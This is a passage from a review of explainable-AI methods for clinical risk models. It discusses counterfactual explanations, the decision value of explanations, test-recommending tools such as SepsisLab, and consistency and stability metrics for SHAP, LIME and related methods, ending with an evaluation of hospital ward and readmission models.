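Here, x is the patient's actual inputs, x′ is the altered inputs, τ is the decision threshold, and F(x) is the set of feasible changes for this patient. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* describes a softer version that balances keeping the change small against getting the prediction close to the desired value.

Suppose high risk starts at 50% for the man at triage. His risk would fall below that if his heart rate were 85 instead of 112, or if he were 51 instead of 71. To compare the two changes, the software divides each by how much that input typically varies, say 18 beats and 25 years. The heart rate change is then 27 / 18 = 1.5, and the age change is 20 / 25 = 0.8. Without a feasibility rule, the search returns the smaller change, which is useless here because he cannot become younger. With his age fixed at 71,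 it returns the heart rate change. Some tools let the user set such limits for every input. One of them, DiCE, also returns several different answers, as *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification* explains.

Feasibility rules don't make the answer a treatment. Brown and colleagues used a method that changes as few inputs as possible and takes the new values from other patients. In their example, the patient would leave the top 5% of risk with a slower heart rate, slower breathing, higher blood pressure and less delivered oxygen. A nurse can turn down the oxygen, and the score might fall, but a patient who needed that oxygen would get worse. In the heart failure interviews, one cardiologist feared the same kind of mistake, a needless transfusion. The method checks only how the changes would affect the model's output, so a safe display would have to mark which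 changes are actions to take and which are signs of recovery.

Tonekaboni and colleagues understandably ruled out counterfactuals for urgent decisions in intensive care, on the grounds that these explanations overload clinicians. If a counterfactual changes four inputs, the clinician has to compare eight numbers and imagine a second patient while the real one is deteriorating.

The survey by Brown and colleagues weakens the objection a little. Participants, who worked in critical care and hospital medicine, rated their understanding of counterfactuals at 0.67 on a scale from −2 to +2, against 0.88 for attributions. Of the 18 who wanted several types of explanation together, 15 included counterfactuals. When participants ranked the five features they thought most important, they changed the rank of 0.81 features on average after seeing an attribution and 0.54 after a counterfactual. But this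 task suits attributions, because an attribution chart is already a ranked list. The survey took 48 minutes on average and no participant was treating a deteriorating patient at the time, so the results don't show whether counterfactuals are fast enough. Counterfactuals seem a poor choice for a cardiac arrest alarm and a more reasonable one for a ward round, provided the display deals with the oxygen problem.

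### What an explanation is worth to a decision

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, treat an explanation as information and value it by how much it can improve a particular decision, so one can calculate its actionability.

Suppose a deterioration alert sounds for a ward patient. In similar past alerts, the cause was respiratory 60% of the time and sepsis 40%. The clinician has time for one test, a chest X-ray for a respiratory cause or blood tests for sepsis, and the choice is right if the test matches the cause. Without an explanation, the best policy is to order the X-ray every time, which is right in 60 of 100 alerts.

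The table shows 100 alerts, each now with an explanation that names a cause. The explanation names the true cause 75% of the time in the first case and 55% of the time in the second.

| Accuracy of the explanation | Cause it names | Truly respiratory | Truly sepsis | Best test | Right choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | Respiratory | 45 | 10 | X-ray | 45 |
| 75% | Sepsis | 15 | 30 | Blood tests | 30 |
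| 55% | Respiratory | 33 | 18 | X-ray | 33 |
| 55% | Sepsis | 27 | 22 | X-ray | 27 |

With the better explanation, the clinician makes 45 + 30 = 75 right choices, a gain of 15. With the weaker one, a respiratory cause is still more likely even when the explanation names sepsis (27 against 22), so she should order the X-ray regardless. She makes 33 + 27 = 60 right choices and gains nothing. If she simply obeyed the weaker explanation, she would be right 55 times, which is worse than ignoring it. In general:

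value = average result when choosing the best action after each explanation − result of the best single action without one

Allenbrand (2026), in *DECIDE-Lab*, proves the corresponding rule for laboratory tests: even ignoring costs, a test has value only if at least one possible result would change the action. The weaker explanation fails by this rule because it would not change the action, although it carries some information about the cause.

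Whether an explanation is useful depends on the stakes as well as its accuracy. In the example, an explanation has to be right more than 60% of the time to be useful. If choosing the right test matters twice as much in sepsis as in a respiratory case, the best default becomes the blood tests, and an explanation has to be right more than about 57% of the time.

The same reasoning covers treatment. Allenbrand's formula puts the probability at which treatment becomes worthwhile at

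harm of needless treatment / (harm of needless treatment + harm of missed disease)

If missing sepsis is four times as bad as giving antibiotics needlessly, a doctor should give antibiotics when the probability of sepsis is above 1 / (1 + 4) = 20%. An explanation that lowers her estimate from 45% to 30% is informative, but she should still give the antibiotics.

Choosing the baseline is the hard part. Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation computed from a patient's inputs and the model's prediction adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who already has both. It can help people only because they lack the time or ability to extract everything from the record. A fair baseline is therefore how well clinicians do with the record and the score alone, which is probably better than always guessing the most common cause. If the nurse already picks the right test 80% of the time, an explanation that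 is right 75% of the time helps only if it corrects more of her mistakes than it causes.

Guo and colleagues also distinguish between how much an explanation could improve decisions and how much it actually does. If the nurse switches to blood tests only half the times the better explanation names sepsis, she gains 7.5 right choices per 100 alerts instead of 15, and a trial would have to record the tests ordered to detect this. In a chest X-ray example, they found that displays of similar patients carried more information about the right decision than SHAP did, though far less than the patient's full data. How much clinicians like SHAP charts is therefore a poor guide to how much those charts can improve a decision.

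### Asking clinicians whether an explanation is actionable

Most researchers ask clinicians to rate actionability instead of calculating it. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* suggests having several experts rate explanations on a four-point scale from "Not actionable at all" to highly actionable. *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI* (2024) draws on ideas from other fields. It describes an instrument for judging management research that requires evidence that a decision causes its outcome. A general rating of helpfulness doesn't require that evidence.

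The Italian study *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* shows what such ratings can and can't establish. Its ten participants, five in emergency medicine and five in infectious diseases, each assessed ten real COVID-19 cases from their own hospital. For each case, they saw predictions of whether the patient needed a hospital bed or could go home, with three explanations. Two of these, SHAP and AraucanaXAI, explained the same opaque model. AraucanaXAI grows a small decision tree around the patient's case and can express it as if-then rules. The third was a Bayesian network, a separate model explained by its own diagram of linked probabilities.

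Participants rated, from 1 to 6, whether they found the explanation intuitively understandable and whether it helped them make a proper decision about the case. SHAP scored highest on both and the Bayesian network lowest. The two ratings tended to rise together, with correlations above 0.45 overall, so they may partly reflect the same impression. The exceptions were both for AraucanaXAI, where the correlation was only 0.17 among the emergency doctors and 0.27 among the less experienced clinicians. Infectious disease specialists picked SHAP as the most suitable explanation 72% of the time. Emergency doctors picked it 44% of the time and AraucanaXAI 36%, and one emergency doctor liked how AraucanaXAI's trees resembled the flowcharts used in emergency medicine.

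However, the researchers chose the cases so that half the predictions were wrong, and participants agreed with 86% of them on average. Even if they accepted every correct prediction, they must have accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones. They therefore rated the explanations as helping them decide while agreeing with most of the wrong predictions. A prediction counted as wrong if it differed from what the hospital did with the patient during the pandemic. Some of these patients were probably borderline, so not every agreement with a wrong prediction was a clinical error. The agreement also can't be attributed to any one explanation, because participants gave their verdict once, after seeing all three, and the researchers didn't record what they would have decided beforehand.

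Two clinicians, one from each specialty, rated each case, and no pair reached even moderate agreement on how understandable or actionable the explanations were. So it may make little sense to call an explanation actionable without saying for whom.

### Tools that suggest the next test

A more direct approach is for the software to recommend the next step, which some of Rahman and colleagues' participants wanted. One junior nurse wanted an alert to show a probable sepsis trigger instead of just a temperature or heart rate, much like the explanation in the example above that gives a cause.

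SepsisLab, a prototype that Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023) describe in *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making*, recommends laboratory tests. The team first interviewed six clinicians whose hospital used a commercial sepsis alert. They found it unhelpful, partly because it weighed in on the final diagnosis when what they lacked was data. SepsisLab predicts the risk of sepsis over the coming hours and shows how uncertain that prediction is. To rank the missing tests, it fills in each one with many plausible results, works out how uncertain the prediction would be after each result, and averages:

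expected benefit of test i = current uncertainty − average uncertainty once test i is known

The test with the largest benefit goes to the top of the list, and clinicians can click on it to see how the forecast would narrow. In a check on past patients, the model scored 0.79 with no laboratory results, 0.90 with all of them, and 0.89 with only the 9.6% of results that the algorithm picked. The score is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it.

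All six clinicians said they would use the recommendations. "You got it, buddy, I will order those labs", said one. But the same six had helped to shape the design, they looked at ten past patients in sessions of about half an hour, and nobody measured what they ordered on a ward. The decision calculation also shows that the ranking can favour a test that wouldn't change treatment. A test that narrows the forecast from 60–95% to 75–85% reduces uncertainty a lot, but it is no use if the doctor would give antibiotics at any of those values. One participant spoke of "what AI wants me to order", but ordering a test that makes the forecast more certain doesn't necessarily help the patient.

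DECIDE-Lab, Allenbrand's framework, starts from the pending decision instead. It values a test by whether the result could move the patient across a treatment threshold, minus the test's cost and delay. In its sepsis illustration, a very sensitive test becomes more attractive as the assumed harm of a missed case grows, even if it produces more false alarms. The framework's logic is better, but there is even less evidence about how it affects clinicians' behaviour, because the parameters are invented and no clinicians used it.

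Other claims about testing are also estimates. *Artificial Intelligence in the Fight Against Antimicrobial Resistance*, a 2026 review, describes a model for suspected bloodstream infection that could have cut blood cultures by 29% while missing 1.1% of infections. This estimate comes from applying a cutoff to old records, and doctors might not skip a culture because of a model's output.

*Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (2026) provides better evidence that AI output can change test choices. In the study, emergency physicians looked for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. After an AI alert, the share of cases in which they would order a CT scan rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. The researchers had instead expected AI to reduce needless scans. Most of the extra scans were for patients who did have a collapsed lung, so the change was largely useful. However, the orders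 were simulated, and the physicians changed them in response to an alert about a finding, not an explanation of it.

In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested 228 US critical care physicians on six difficult cases in which the AI's advice was often poor. Physicians who saw a simple recommendation chose the optimal treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the advice. Those who got a less prescriptive kind of advice chose it 42.9% of the time. Sivaraman and colleagues think the simple recommendation prompted physicians to reconsider their own assessment and then adapt or improve on the advice. If so, advice can inform a next step that it doesn't recommend, and counting how often clinicians follow it would miss this benefit.

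## Does the explanation change only when it should?

A nurse who acts on the longest bar in a chart assumes that it reflects the patient in front of her. If retraining the model would have changed the bar, she is partly acting on chance. The consistency criterion is meant to rule this out. Tonekaboni and colleagues require that different predictions come with discernibly different explanations and that explanations not vary with design choices. They add that an explanation that fails either requirement cannot be reliably actionable. Developers can test both requirements without clinicians by changing one thing at a time and comparing the results.

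### What "injective" can mean

The original definition says explanations should be "injective", meaning that two different inputs can never share one. This requirement depends on what counts as the input. If the input is the prediction, scores of 35% and 70% must never share an explanation. But explanation methods use the whole input, not just the prediction, so two patients with equal risk may rightly get different explanations. Suppose a 34-year-old woman arrives with low oxygen saturation and fast breathing, and the triage model gives her a 70% chance of admission, the same as the 71-year-old man with the fast pulse. Her chart should list her oxygen and breathing, and his should list his heart rate and age.

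If the input is the whole patient record, strict injectivity, which requires different inputs to get different explanations, is too restrictive. Two patients who differ only in something the model ignores should get the same explanation, which an injective mapping would not allow. The requirement is also too weak, because bars of 30.0 and 30.1 points would count as different even though they look identical on a screen. The looser wording, which requires a discernible change in the explanation whenever the prediction changes, is more workable.

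SHAP meets this requirement in theory. Two different predictions give shares with different totals, so the shares cannot all be the same. A simplified display can lose this property. If the man's pulse settles and his score drops to 45%, his bars might shrink from 30 and 20 points to 13 and 12, but a display that names only the top two factors would show "heart rate, age" both times.

Rules can hide even larger differences in the model's score. Anchors, a method that explains a prediction with an if-then rule, looks for conditions under which the model nearly always predicts the same class. Qureshi, Noor and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability in action*, tested it on four public health datasets. With the least strict setting, the average rule applied to 29% of the records of Caesarean births. Two patients who match the same rule could have scores of 55% and 95% and still get the same explanation.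 Developers could check for this by showing clinicians the explanations for pairs of patients whose scores differ by at least 20 points and asking which explanation goes with the higher score.

### Small changes in the measurements

An explanation should barely move when the patient's measurements barely move. Local sensitivity expresses this as a ratio:

sensitivity at x = largest value of ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖ for x′ in N(x)

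E(x) is the explanation for the patient's inputs x, N(x) is a set of inputs similar to x, and the double bars denote the size of a difference. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed a measure of this kind in a 2018 paper, which *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) cites.

The result depends heavily on the neighbourhood. If it is too wide, it includes patients who really are different, and if it is too narrow, it tests changes that no monitor could detect. A sensible width is the measurement error of the bedside device. Suppose the pulse monitor is accurate to within 3 beats a minute, so the man's true heart rate could be from 109 to 115. At 109 the model gives 69% instead of 70%. A steady method changes his heart rate and age bars from 30 and 20 points to 29 and 20, which is 1 point over 3 beats, or about 0.3 points per beat. An erratic method changes them to 15 and 34, a total change of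 29 points, or nearly 10 per beat. Age then replaces heart rate at the top of the chart, although his heart rate and score have barely changed.

If there are several inputs, the developer can divide the change in each by the error of the device that measures it, which puts changes in pulse and temperature on a common scale. Age has negligible measurement error and should stay fixed. The measure is a maximum, so testing a few random points may miss the worst case.

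An explanation should not be steadier than the model it explains. If the model has a cut-off at a heart rate of 110 beats per minute and its score falls from 70% to 45% at 109, a large change in the explanation's bars accurately reflects the sudden drop in the score. Developers should therefore report the change in the prediction next to the change in the explanation.

Qureshi and colleagues measured something similar by adding a little random noise to each input and averaging the total change in the explanation. One of the methods was LIME, which makes altered copies of the patient's record, runs the model on them and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. Its explanations moved by 0.042 to 0.067 on average across the four datasets. SHAP explanations of the same model moved by 0.013 or less. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.01 on the encoded inputs, including inputs where the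 number is just a code for a category. For a pulse recorded in beats per minute, that would be a hundredth of a beat. Qureshi and colleagues accordingly warn that their scores are not evidence of stability under clinically realistic variation. (For a language model, the counterpart of noise is rewording the case without changing its facts.)

### Missing values and repeated measurements

An explanation can change when the patient's record is updated, even if the patient's condition has stayed the same. Many models fill in a missing laboratory value with a typical one and add a flag to mark it as missing. When the real result arrives, the flag flips and the explanation may change.

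Boulanger (2026), in *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support*, describes a model that predicts deterioration in cardiac intensive care and recalculates the risk every five minutes. In a sample of 180 five-minute windows with raised scores, the top factor was a missing-value flag 23% of the time, nearly always for lactate. In 18% of the windows, the top two factors were a laboratory value and the missing-value flag for the same test. A clinician could then read that low lactate lowers the patient's risk and that missing lactate raises it. Boulanger points out that doctors order a lactate test when they are worried, so the flag partly reflects what the team already suspected.

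In 2019 Tonekaboni and colleagues noted that researchers had only briefly studied consistency when data are missing. A simple test is to generate the explanation with a known result hidden, generate it again with the result restored, and compare the two. If the score hardly changes but the bars change order, the difference in the display comes from record-keeping. Boulanger's revised software labels each factor as physiology or care process, so the clinician can at least see which kind of change has occurred.

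The model produces a new explanation for a monitored patient every few minutes, so developers can count how often the top factor changes while the score stays within, say, 5 points. However, many explanations may come from relatively few patients. Boulanger tested the model's accuracy on 435,307 windows from only 5,049 patients, and windows from one patient resemble each other. When he resampled whole patients instead of single windows, the confidence intervals became 3.6 to 3.9 times wider. Estimates of explanation stability need the same correction, or a few very stable patients will make the method look better than it is.

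### Measuring agreement between two explanations

When developers change the design, they get two explanations for one patient and need a number for how far they agree. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compares explanation methods with several such measures, and *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) sets out the formulas. Three of them cover most needs:

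feature agreement = inputs in both top-k lists / k

sign agreement = inputs in both top-k lists with the same sign / k

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Here k is the length of the lists, n is the number of inputs ranked, and d is the difference between an input's two ranks. This version of rank correlation assumes no ties. The sign shows whether the input raised or lowered the prediction.

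Suppose one chart ranks heart rate, breathing rate, oxygen saturation and temperature in that order, and another swaps the first two. Both charts have the same top two inputs, so feature agreement for k = 2 is 1. If heart rate raises the risk in one chart and lowers it in the other, sign agreement is 1/2. Two inputs have moved by one rank each, so the rank correlation is 1 − 6 × 2 / (4 × 15) = 0.8. Despite this high correlation, a nurse who reads only the top line would see a different factor in each chart.

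Feature agreement also depends on how many inputs the model has. It always equals 1 when k equals that number. Two random lists of three inputs share 60% of their entries on average if the model has five inputs, and 3.5% if it has 86. A score of 0.5 would therefore be below chance for the first model and far above it for the second, so studies should report the chance level too.

Some researchers use cosine similarity, which treats each chart as an arrow and measures how closely the arrows align. *NEURON* (2026), a paper on a clinical explanation system, reports an average similarity of 0.96 between a fixed set of SHAP values and resampled ones over 30 runs. This suggests that the overall pattern is stable, but the order of the bars could still change. If the man's bars changed from 30 and 20 to 20 and 30, the cosine similarity would still be 0.92.

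### Same design, different draw

SHAP fills in missing inputs with values from other patients, so its shares depend on which patients the developer picks. Boulanger redrew this background sample ten times at each of several sizes and compared the top five factors. The average overlap was 0.776 with 25 background windows and 0.869 with 100, with little gain beyond that. Boulanger calculates that 0.869 corresponds to about 4.65 shared factors out of five. The model and the patients being explained stayed the same, so all of the variation came from the draw. The bedside summary names only two factors, and Boulanger has not yet measured how stable those two are.

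Retraining is a harder test because the model itself changes. Most training procedures involve some randomness, controlled by a number called the seed, and two seeds can produce models that predict equally well but use the inputs differently. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be at once faithful to the model, stable under retraining, and complete, meaning that it always places one of any two inputs above the other.

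Their proof uses two inputs that rise and fall together, such as systolic pressure and mean arterial pressure. A model trained with one random seed may rely mostly on systolic pressure, while a model trained with another relies mostly on mean pressure. A faithful ranking must put each model's main input first, but a stable ranking must be the same for both models. If the ranking also has to place one input above the other, it cannot be both faithful and stable.

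Gradient boosting, a popular method that builds many small decision trees in sequence, can divide credit very unevenly between two correlated inputs. Whichever input the model picks first absorbs most of the signal they share. In the idealised case, it gets 1 / (1 − ρ²) times the credit of the other, where ρ is their correlation. At ρ = 0.9 that is more than five times the credit, even though the input may have been picked first by chance. In a survey of 77 public datasets, Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68%.

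The proposed remedy is to train at least 25 models with different seeds and average their SHAP importances, which brings reversals below 1%. Inputs that the data can't separate are then ranked as tied. The test for a real difference between two inputs divides their average difference by its standard error across the models. If the average difference is 2 points with a standard deviation of 10 over 25 models, the ratio is 2 / (10 / √25) = 1, which is below the usual cut-off of 1.96, so the chart should show a tie.

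A tie accurately reflects the data, but it may not describe the model the hospital runs. If that model relies almost entirely on systolic pressure, and the systolic reading is wrong, a chart with two equal bars would hide how much the prediction depends on that reading. Hospitals can avoid this mismatch by also using the average of the 25 models for the predictions. Otherwise they have to choose between an explanation of their model and one that would stay the same after retraining.

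The stability of explanations measured on clinical data varies a good deal. *Machine learning prediction of oxygen therapy in pediatric Mycoplasma pneumoniae pneumonia* (2026) drew 100 resamples from a training set of 165. Each of the five leading factors stayed in the top five in at least 98 resamples and had the same direction of effect at least 94% of the time. But this ranking averages over many patients, which makes it steadier than an explanation for one child. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) studied models that read hospital records, mostly from intensive care, using a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate patterns. Only 21% of those patterns were stable across random seeds.

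A new seed can change which model the developers choose. *Reproducibility and Leakage-Controlled Evaluation of Machine-Learning Models for Chronic Kidney Disease Classification* (2026) repeated its model selection 15 times with new seeds. The model from the main analysis ranked first or tied for first in only six of those runs. For the set of inputs the paper highlights, the winning models still classified at least 97.5% of held-out patients correctly, so accuracy would not have revealed the switch.

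### Should a different model have a different explanation?

Taken literally, invariance to design would require a logistic regression and a random forest to have the same explanation whenever they give the same score. This conflicts with faithfulness, because if one model uses heart rate and the other uses blood pressure, their explanation charts should differ. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds that models that agree on their predictions can still disagree on attributions, depending on the type of model. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) similarly finds that agreement in predictions does not guarantee agreement in explanations.

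When developers change only the explanation method, its settings or its background sample, the model stays the same, so any change in the chart comes from how the explanation was produced. When they change the model, a different chart may correctly reflect a change in how the model works. The difference still matters to the clinician, because if ten equally accurate models lead to ten different reasons for the man's score, the clinician can't treat any of them as an established fact about him, even if each is true of its model.

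Hospitals also update their models. A nurse may have learned over a year that the explanation chart usually lists heart rate first. After an update, it may list blood pressure first, even though the model is no more or less accurate. Somebody should tell her that the explanations have changed.

### When two methods disagree about one model

Changing the explanation method while keeping the model fixed often changes the explanation substantially. Qureshi and colleagues applied LIME and SHAP to the same random forest and averaged the rank correlation between the two methods over the leading factors. The average was 0.66 for early diabetes, 0.46 for Caesarean births, 0.16 for breast cancer and 0.08 for diabetic eye disease. *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* (2026) compared three methods, and the highest correlation between any two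 was 0.11.

Agreement also varies within a single study. In *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification*, SHAP and LIME shared between one and four of their top five factors, depending on the model and the stage of disease. The average was 2.5 for logistic regression and 4 for a random forest. *Heart failure risk prediction based on machine learning and interpretability analysis*, also from 2026, reports full agreement on the top three factors, which were ejection fraction, diabetes and age.

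Methods can disagree without any of them being broken, because they measure different things. SHAP divides a prediction among the inputs, LIME approximates the model near one patient, and permutation importance (the third method in the diabetes study) scrambles one input across many patients and records the loss of accuracy. An input can matter a lot by one of these measures and little by another. But a bar chart at triage is rarely labeled with the measure it shows, and a nurse will read all three charts as "why this patient scored high".

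The measures can also exaggerate disagreement. Suppose a deterioration alert sounds for a ward patient. One method lists breathing rate, oxygen saturation and systolic pressure as the top factors, and another lists oxygen flow, minimum saturation and heart rate. The lists share no input, so feature agreement is 0. But both contain two respiratory factors and one circulatory factor, so they agree completely when grouped by body system. A clinician would probably go to the bedside and check the same things after reading either list.

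Grouping is easiest to justify when several inputs come from one measurement. Current and minimum saturation summarize the same signal, and the model's choice between them may be nearly random. In such cases, the kidney disease study adds up the signed contributions of all inputs derived from one clinical variable. Boulanger found that two columns in his model held the same number by mistake, so their bars were meaningful only when added together. *Application of explainable artificial intelligence integrating with electronic health record in oncology*, a 2026 paper, also advises grouping highly correlated inputs and reporting a range for each attribution.

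Grouping inputs by body system is a bigger step, and it can make two methods likely to agree by chance. Suppose a model has 20 inputs, ten respiratory and ten circulatory. A random list of three includes both systems 79% of the time, so two random lists both do so 62% of the time. If two methods both pointed to the lungs and the circulation, that would be weak evidence that either method works. Developers should choose the groups before they see the results and compare the agreement with that of random lists.

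The groups should also fit the decision. "Breathing" may be enough for a bedside check, but treatment decisions need finer groups, because staff set oxygen flow but measure saturation, and low blood pressure calls for a different response from a fast pulse. Adding positive and negative contributions within a group can also hide a conflict. If low lactate lowers the risk by 8 points and the missing-lactate flag raises it by 10, the group shows only +2.

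Some evidence suggests that readers like grouped explanations. Umbrico, Bologna and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight structure-aware explanations for rule-based models*, combined the inputs of a model for arm swelling after radiotherapy into clinically meaningful factors. Potential users rated the result as more interpretable and useful than the raw rules. But the new display also changed the weighting and the presentation, so the ratings can't be attributed to the grouping alone.

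### Stable but uninformative

A chart that showed "heart rate +30, age +20" for every patient would have a local sensitivity of zero. It would also stay the same however the model was retrained or the background sample redrawn. But it would be useless, which is why the definition must also require explanations to change when the prediction changes.

Explanations can be stable and still be of little use to clinicians. TabNet, a neural network that reports which inputs it used, had the most stable explanations of any method on Qureshi and colleagues' breast cancer data, with an average change that rounded to zero, but it classified only 43% of those cases correctly. When Boulanger redrew the background sample for his model, the steadiest attributions were for facts about care and record-keeping, such as time since admission, rather than physiology. These varied about a fifth as much as attributions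 in general, so a developer who selected explanations for stability alone would favour the least clinical ones.

Agreement between methods has the same weakness. The match between SHAP and LIME in the heart failure paper is evidence that the two methods describe the model similarly, but the paper treats it as strong evidence that its three factors are "indisputably the core predictors". Both methods alter inputs and measure how the output changes, so they may share errors, and neither can show that the model has learned the right thing about heart failure.

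Randomising a model's parameters can reveal explanations that ignore the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned parameters of trained image classifiers with random numbers, one layer after another, starting nearest the output. After each step they recomputed the saliency map and compared it with the original. Randomising the parameters destroys what the model learned, so a map that depends on this learning should change a great deal.

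Two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, produced nearly the same map no matter how much of the model was random. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed. Integrated gradients fell in between, because its maps still looked like the original bird to the eye but lost their pattern of positive and negative pixels. Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, which uses no model or training data, and its outlines looked strikingly similar to some of the saliency maps. A radiologist could easily mistake such outlines for a sign that the model had looked at the right structure.

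They also shuffled the labels in the training data and trained a new model on them. Their medical example is a model trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If its explanations match those of a properly trained model, they can't be about the relationship between scan and diagnosis. The same test would work at triage. You could shuffle which past patients were admitted, retrain the model, and see whether heart rate still comes first in the man's chart.

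Later researchers have questioned what a failed sanity check means. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that results depend on the task and the data, and that guided backpropagation passes on tasks designed to control for this. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) argues that methods can fail for reasons other than ignoring the model's parameters. It also notes that integrated gradients passes if the comparison keeps the signs of the attribution scores. A failed check is therefore a reason to investigate a method before using it, but not always to discard it.

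Passing the randomisation test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a method that turned the model's parameters into meaningless noise would easily pass, as new parameters would give new noise. *Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle*, a veterinary study from 2026, calls passing "a weak guarantee". The test still exposed a problem in that study. Randomising the last block of the model changed the predicted disease in a third to two thirds of the images, yet one type of map kept a correlation above 0.93 with the original. A vet would have seen nearly the same heatmap beside a different diagnosis, which the consistency criterion is meant to exclude.

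### Do clinicians mind when methods disagree?

The fourteen Australian intensive care clinicians whom Rahman and colleagues interviewed mostly did not mind when two methods explained the same alert differently, as long as the alert was accurate. For one patient they were shown, only one method listed the vital sign behind the alert. For another, both methods listed it but ranked it differently. Three participants said that different explanations could lead them to the same decision, as different pieces of evidence do elsewhere in medicine. Six considered accurate predictions more important than accurate explanations.

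This tolerance had limits. Three participants warned that ambiguous factors could cause confusion. The senior doctor who said that disagreement was not an issue also said of out-of-context information, "It is sufficient to make me less certain". Rahman and colleagues think that the discrepancies encouraged a healthy scepticism. That is plausible, but they did not measure whether anyone's judgment improved.

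The study used only correct alerts, to test whether a poor explanation would lead clinicians to dismiss a good prediction, so less certainty could only do harm. When an alert is false, the same loss of certainty might help the clinician spot the error, but the study did not test this.

Flagging alerts whose explanations conflict would be useful if explanation methods disagree more often about false alerts than about true ones. Suppose 30 of 100 alerts are false, and two methods disagree about 18 of the false alerts and 21 of the 70 true ones. An alert with conflicting explanations is then false 46% of the time (18 of 39), compared with 20% (12 of 61) for an alert with matching explanations. The flag would give the clinician a good reason to look again. If the methods disagreed about only 9 of the false alerts, the chance of a false alert would be 30% either way, and the flag would be a distraction.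 Developers can count these disagreements in past records, but testing whether clinicians would use the flag well requires showing them some false alerts.

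## What did the criteria show when applied to hospital models?

In 2023, Aida Brankovic and colleagues, mostly at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, made an early attempt to apply all three criteria to models built from hospital records. Their paper, *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models*, covers two prediction tasks. The first uses records of adults on the wards of a Brisbane hospital to predict whether, in the next eight hours, a patient will have a "red flag", an alarm for a dangerous change in a measurement such as blood pressure. The second uses records of child inpatients to predict readmission within 30 days of discharge.

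For each task, the researchers trained a logistic regression, a set of boosted trees and a neural network, five times each. The regression's coefficients served as its explanation. They applied SHAP to the trees and the network, and Deep Taylor Decomposition to the network alone. Deep Taylor Decomposition works backwards from the network's output layer by layer, dividing each unit's value among the units that fed into it until every share reaches an input. The shares are never negative here, so they show how much an input mattered but not whether it raised or lowered the risk.

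The researchers had to choose what to measure for each criterion.

| Criterion | What they measured | What this leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Domain-appropriate representation | Whether the top factors across all patients were ones that clinical experts considered important | Whether staff already know them, and whether staff can read the explanation |
| Actionability | Whether the top factor for a patient matched the measurement that later set off the red flag | Whether anyone would do anything differently |
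| Consistency | Whether rankings and signs stayed the same over five runs, and whether SHAP gave similar rankings for the trees and the network | Whether the explanation changes when the prediction does |

They left out the last item because they read it as a requirement for causal explanations, which neither SHAP nor Deep Taylor Decomposition provides. But you can test it without a causal claim by changing an input and checking whether the score and the explanation both change.

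### Which factors came first

In the first run on the ward data, length of stay ranked first or second in the lists from all four combinations of model and explanation. Three of the lists also included the number of vital signs recorded, which partly reflects how closely nurses were already watching the patient. Brankovic and colleagues judged the lists to be in line with what their clinical collaborators considered important. By the original definition, these two factors look weaker because staff already know both and neither indicates what to do next.

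For readmission, the number of previous inpatient stays ranked first in all four lists, and experts had also suggested it. Some lists included the source of admission or whether the admission was planned, which the researchers thought might be less clinically relevant than recent pathology results. They used no rating scale or pass mark, so this part of the study relies on their judgment of plausibility.

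The lists also depend on the model. In the companion paper *Elucidating Discrepancy in Explanations of Predictive Models Developed Using EMR*, Brankovic, Huang and colleagues applied Deep Taylor Decomposition to a different kind of neural network, trained on ward data from the same hospital and period. Three of the top five factors were the same as in the 2023 study, but level of consciousness, which wasn't in that study's top five, came first, and length of stay, which had been second, dropped out of the top five.

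### Matching the recorded trigger

Unlike most clinical datasets, the ward dataset records which measurement set off each red flag: blood pressure, pulse, oxygen saturation, breathing rate or one of two alertness scores. For every correctly predicted red flag, the researchers compared the top factor with the first trigger in the eight-hour window. Related values counted as a match, so "minimum oxygen saturation" matched an oxygen saturation trigger.

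The first two rows below are the reported results, as percentages of correct predictions. The other two follow from them by arithmetic.

| | Boosted trees with SHAP | Neural network with SHAP | Neural network with Deep Taylor Decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top factor matched the trigger | 48% | 69% | 73% |
| Top factor was administrative, such as length of stay | 37% | 13% | 2.7% |
| Top factor was something else | 15% | 18% | 24% |
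| Match rate after dropping the administrative cases | 76% | 79% | 75% |

The paper reports that matching "jumped to 75-80%" once the researchers dropped the cases led by an administrative factor, and describes this level as clinically relevant. For the boosted trees, the calculation is 0.48 / (1 − 0.37), or about 0.76. The explanations did not improve. The misses left the denominator. (The paper's discussion puts the dropped share at 40% instead of 37%, which would make the result 80%.)

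These cases could reasonably be dropped, because length of stay can't set off a red flag, so an explanation that puts it first can never match, even if the model relied on it. But a nurse who gets the alert still sees "length of stay" at the top, so 48% better describes what she would experience. The higher figure measures only how often the top factor is right when it isn't administrative, and by that measure the three combinations hardly differ. Most of the gap between the trees and the network comes from how often an administrative factor led the list.

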